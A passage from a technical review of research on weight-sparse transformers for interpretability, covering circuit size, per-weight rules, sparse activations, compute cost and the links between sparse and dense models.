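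Normalization explains part of the problem. Removing nodes shortens the stream vector, and the final normalization enlarges whatever is left, so a few weak contributions can look sufficient. When Drori fixed the normalization factors at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. However, Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Drori thinks using averages might give more faithful circuits, but the pronoun task would then need about 100 nodes. The criticism applies to the search method, and Drori says it is little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is promising.

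Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which a circuit must still work when the nodes outside it take values from unrelated texts.

Counting weights can also make a sparse model's circuits look simpler than they are. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from trained image classifiers, then trained them further to recover accuracy. The circuits for recognizing a class had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but only because the whole model had fewer weights. The circuits used slightly more nodes than before. Dense circuits used 15.0 percent of the nodes on average, and circuits in the main pruned models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

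This doesn't refute the language-model result. Zhang removed weights after training, while Gao and colleagues' models are far sparser and become sparse during training, so their features can adapt. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks, though with the search method that Drori criticizes. The factor of 16 probably reflects both a real simplification and fewer connections per node.

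### Reading one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing tasks. They deleted one nonzero feed-forward weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is a number". To pass, a rule had to cover no more than half of all positions. Restoring the weight only where the rule held had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else no more than 25 percent. The strictest count includes only weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new samples of text:

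| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture, but the sparse one has about 2 percent as many nonzero weights. The dense model therefore has roughly eight times as many explained weights, but also more than 50 times as many unexplained ones, which matters more to someone who wants to understand the whole model.

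The rules are mostly simple tests of one or two neighbouring tokens, and they specify when a weight matters but not what it does. In one neuron that responds to numbers, separate incoming weights handled one-, two- and three-digit numbers. The rules can't express longer-range conditions such as being inside a quotation, so some weights that failed may still have a clear role. The comparison also isn't matched for loss.

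### Do sparse activations add anything?

The sparse models constrain both weights and activations, so Gao and colleagues varied the two constraints separately. With model size and the number of nonzero weights fixed, making activations somewhat sparser improved the tradeoff between circuit size and loss. Beyond a certain point, further sparsity made the tradeoff worse, and other settings gave both smaller circuits and lower loss.

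The sparse-weight models usually keep 1 in 4 activations, compared with 1 in 32 in a TopK language model of width 2,048 and about 1 neuron in 1,000 in the main Sparse Transformer. The best fraction to keep probably depends on what else constrains the model, because Gao and colleagues found that with sparse weights, more activations can stay nonzero before features become polysemantic. On this evidence, a mild limit on activations is a useful addition to sparse weights, but a severe limit does more harm than good.

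The conclusion depends on measuring readability by circuit size. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing every activation in a circuit with one of two values, which would give the discrete readings that Mehta wanted. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, where circuits are larger, though the results were noisy. Some useful coordinates can't be reduced to two values. One coordinate in the bracket circuit takes three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list.

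### The cost

Sparser weights give smaller circuits but higher loss. This tradeoff improves when a model gains neurons and coordinates but keeps the same number of nonzero weights. Longer training, by contrast, lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because scattered nonzero weights are poorly suited to a chip's fastest units, which multiply dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other units. Training also has to calculate gradients for the zeroed weights, since any of them might become nonzero again.

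Better software could reduce the overhead, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way. They suggest building a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, in the hope that larger dense models contain similar circuits.

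### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

Gao and colleagues also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which are learned maps between the two models' residual streams at each layer. Besides the usual loss, training penalized differences between the mapped and actual activations, as well as poor predictions when either model took over partway through from the other's mapped activations.

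A researcher can then find a readable coordinate in the sparse model, change it, and use the bridge to transfer the change to the dense model. In one test, the team changed a coordinate that distinguishes quotation marks so that a double-quoted string looked single-quoted. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another test, they made a line beginning with "return" look like one beginning with "while", which should end in a colon. The dense model's probability of a colon rose less sharply. Both tests used a four-layer dense model and coordinates that the team picked by hand, so they show only that such a transfer is possible.

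It is hard to establish how much sparse and dense models have in common. Gao and colleagues found that both kinds of model struggle with largely the same tokens. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from the dense version with those from a version in which 75 percent of the weights were zero. The circuits shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. They seemed to share many attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

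Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, do without the second model. They approximate each weight matrix of a trained dense model by a product AB of two sparse matrices. The intermediate values passed between A and B become new units, each with relatively few incoming and outgoing connections. When they replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small and retrained the nonzero entries, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained with sparse weights from the start and with about the same number of nonzero weights.

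The replacement used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, but the first figure excludes the text OpenAI originally trained GPT-2 on. The two models' circuits were broadly comparable on two tasks. On two others, deleting the sparse model's circuit did little or no damage, so the search had missed what the model relied on. But the sparse model was a weak version of the rival method, because only about 68 percent of its weights were zero and Yan and colleagues had switched off the limit on activations.

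They also checked whether sparse connections mattered or whether splitting a matrix into units was enough. Two exact but dense factorizations, one based on a random rotation, needed more connections than the sparse one for the same behaviour. Part of that gap is automatic, because every dense unit connects to all the inputs and outputs. Even with sparse factors, the new units write to GPT-2's original stream coordinates, which GPT-2 wasn't trained to make meaningful. Training a model with sparse weights can change what its coordinates represent, which factorizing the weights afterwards can't do.
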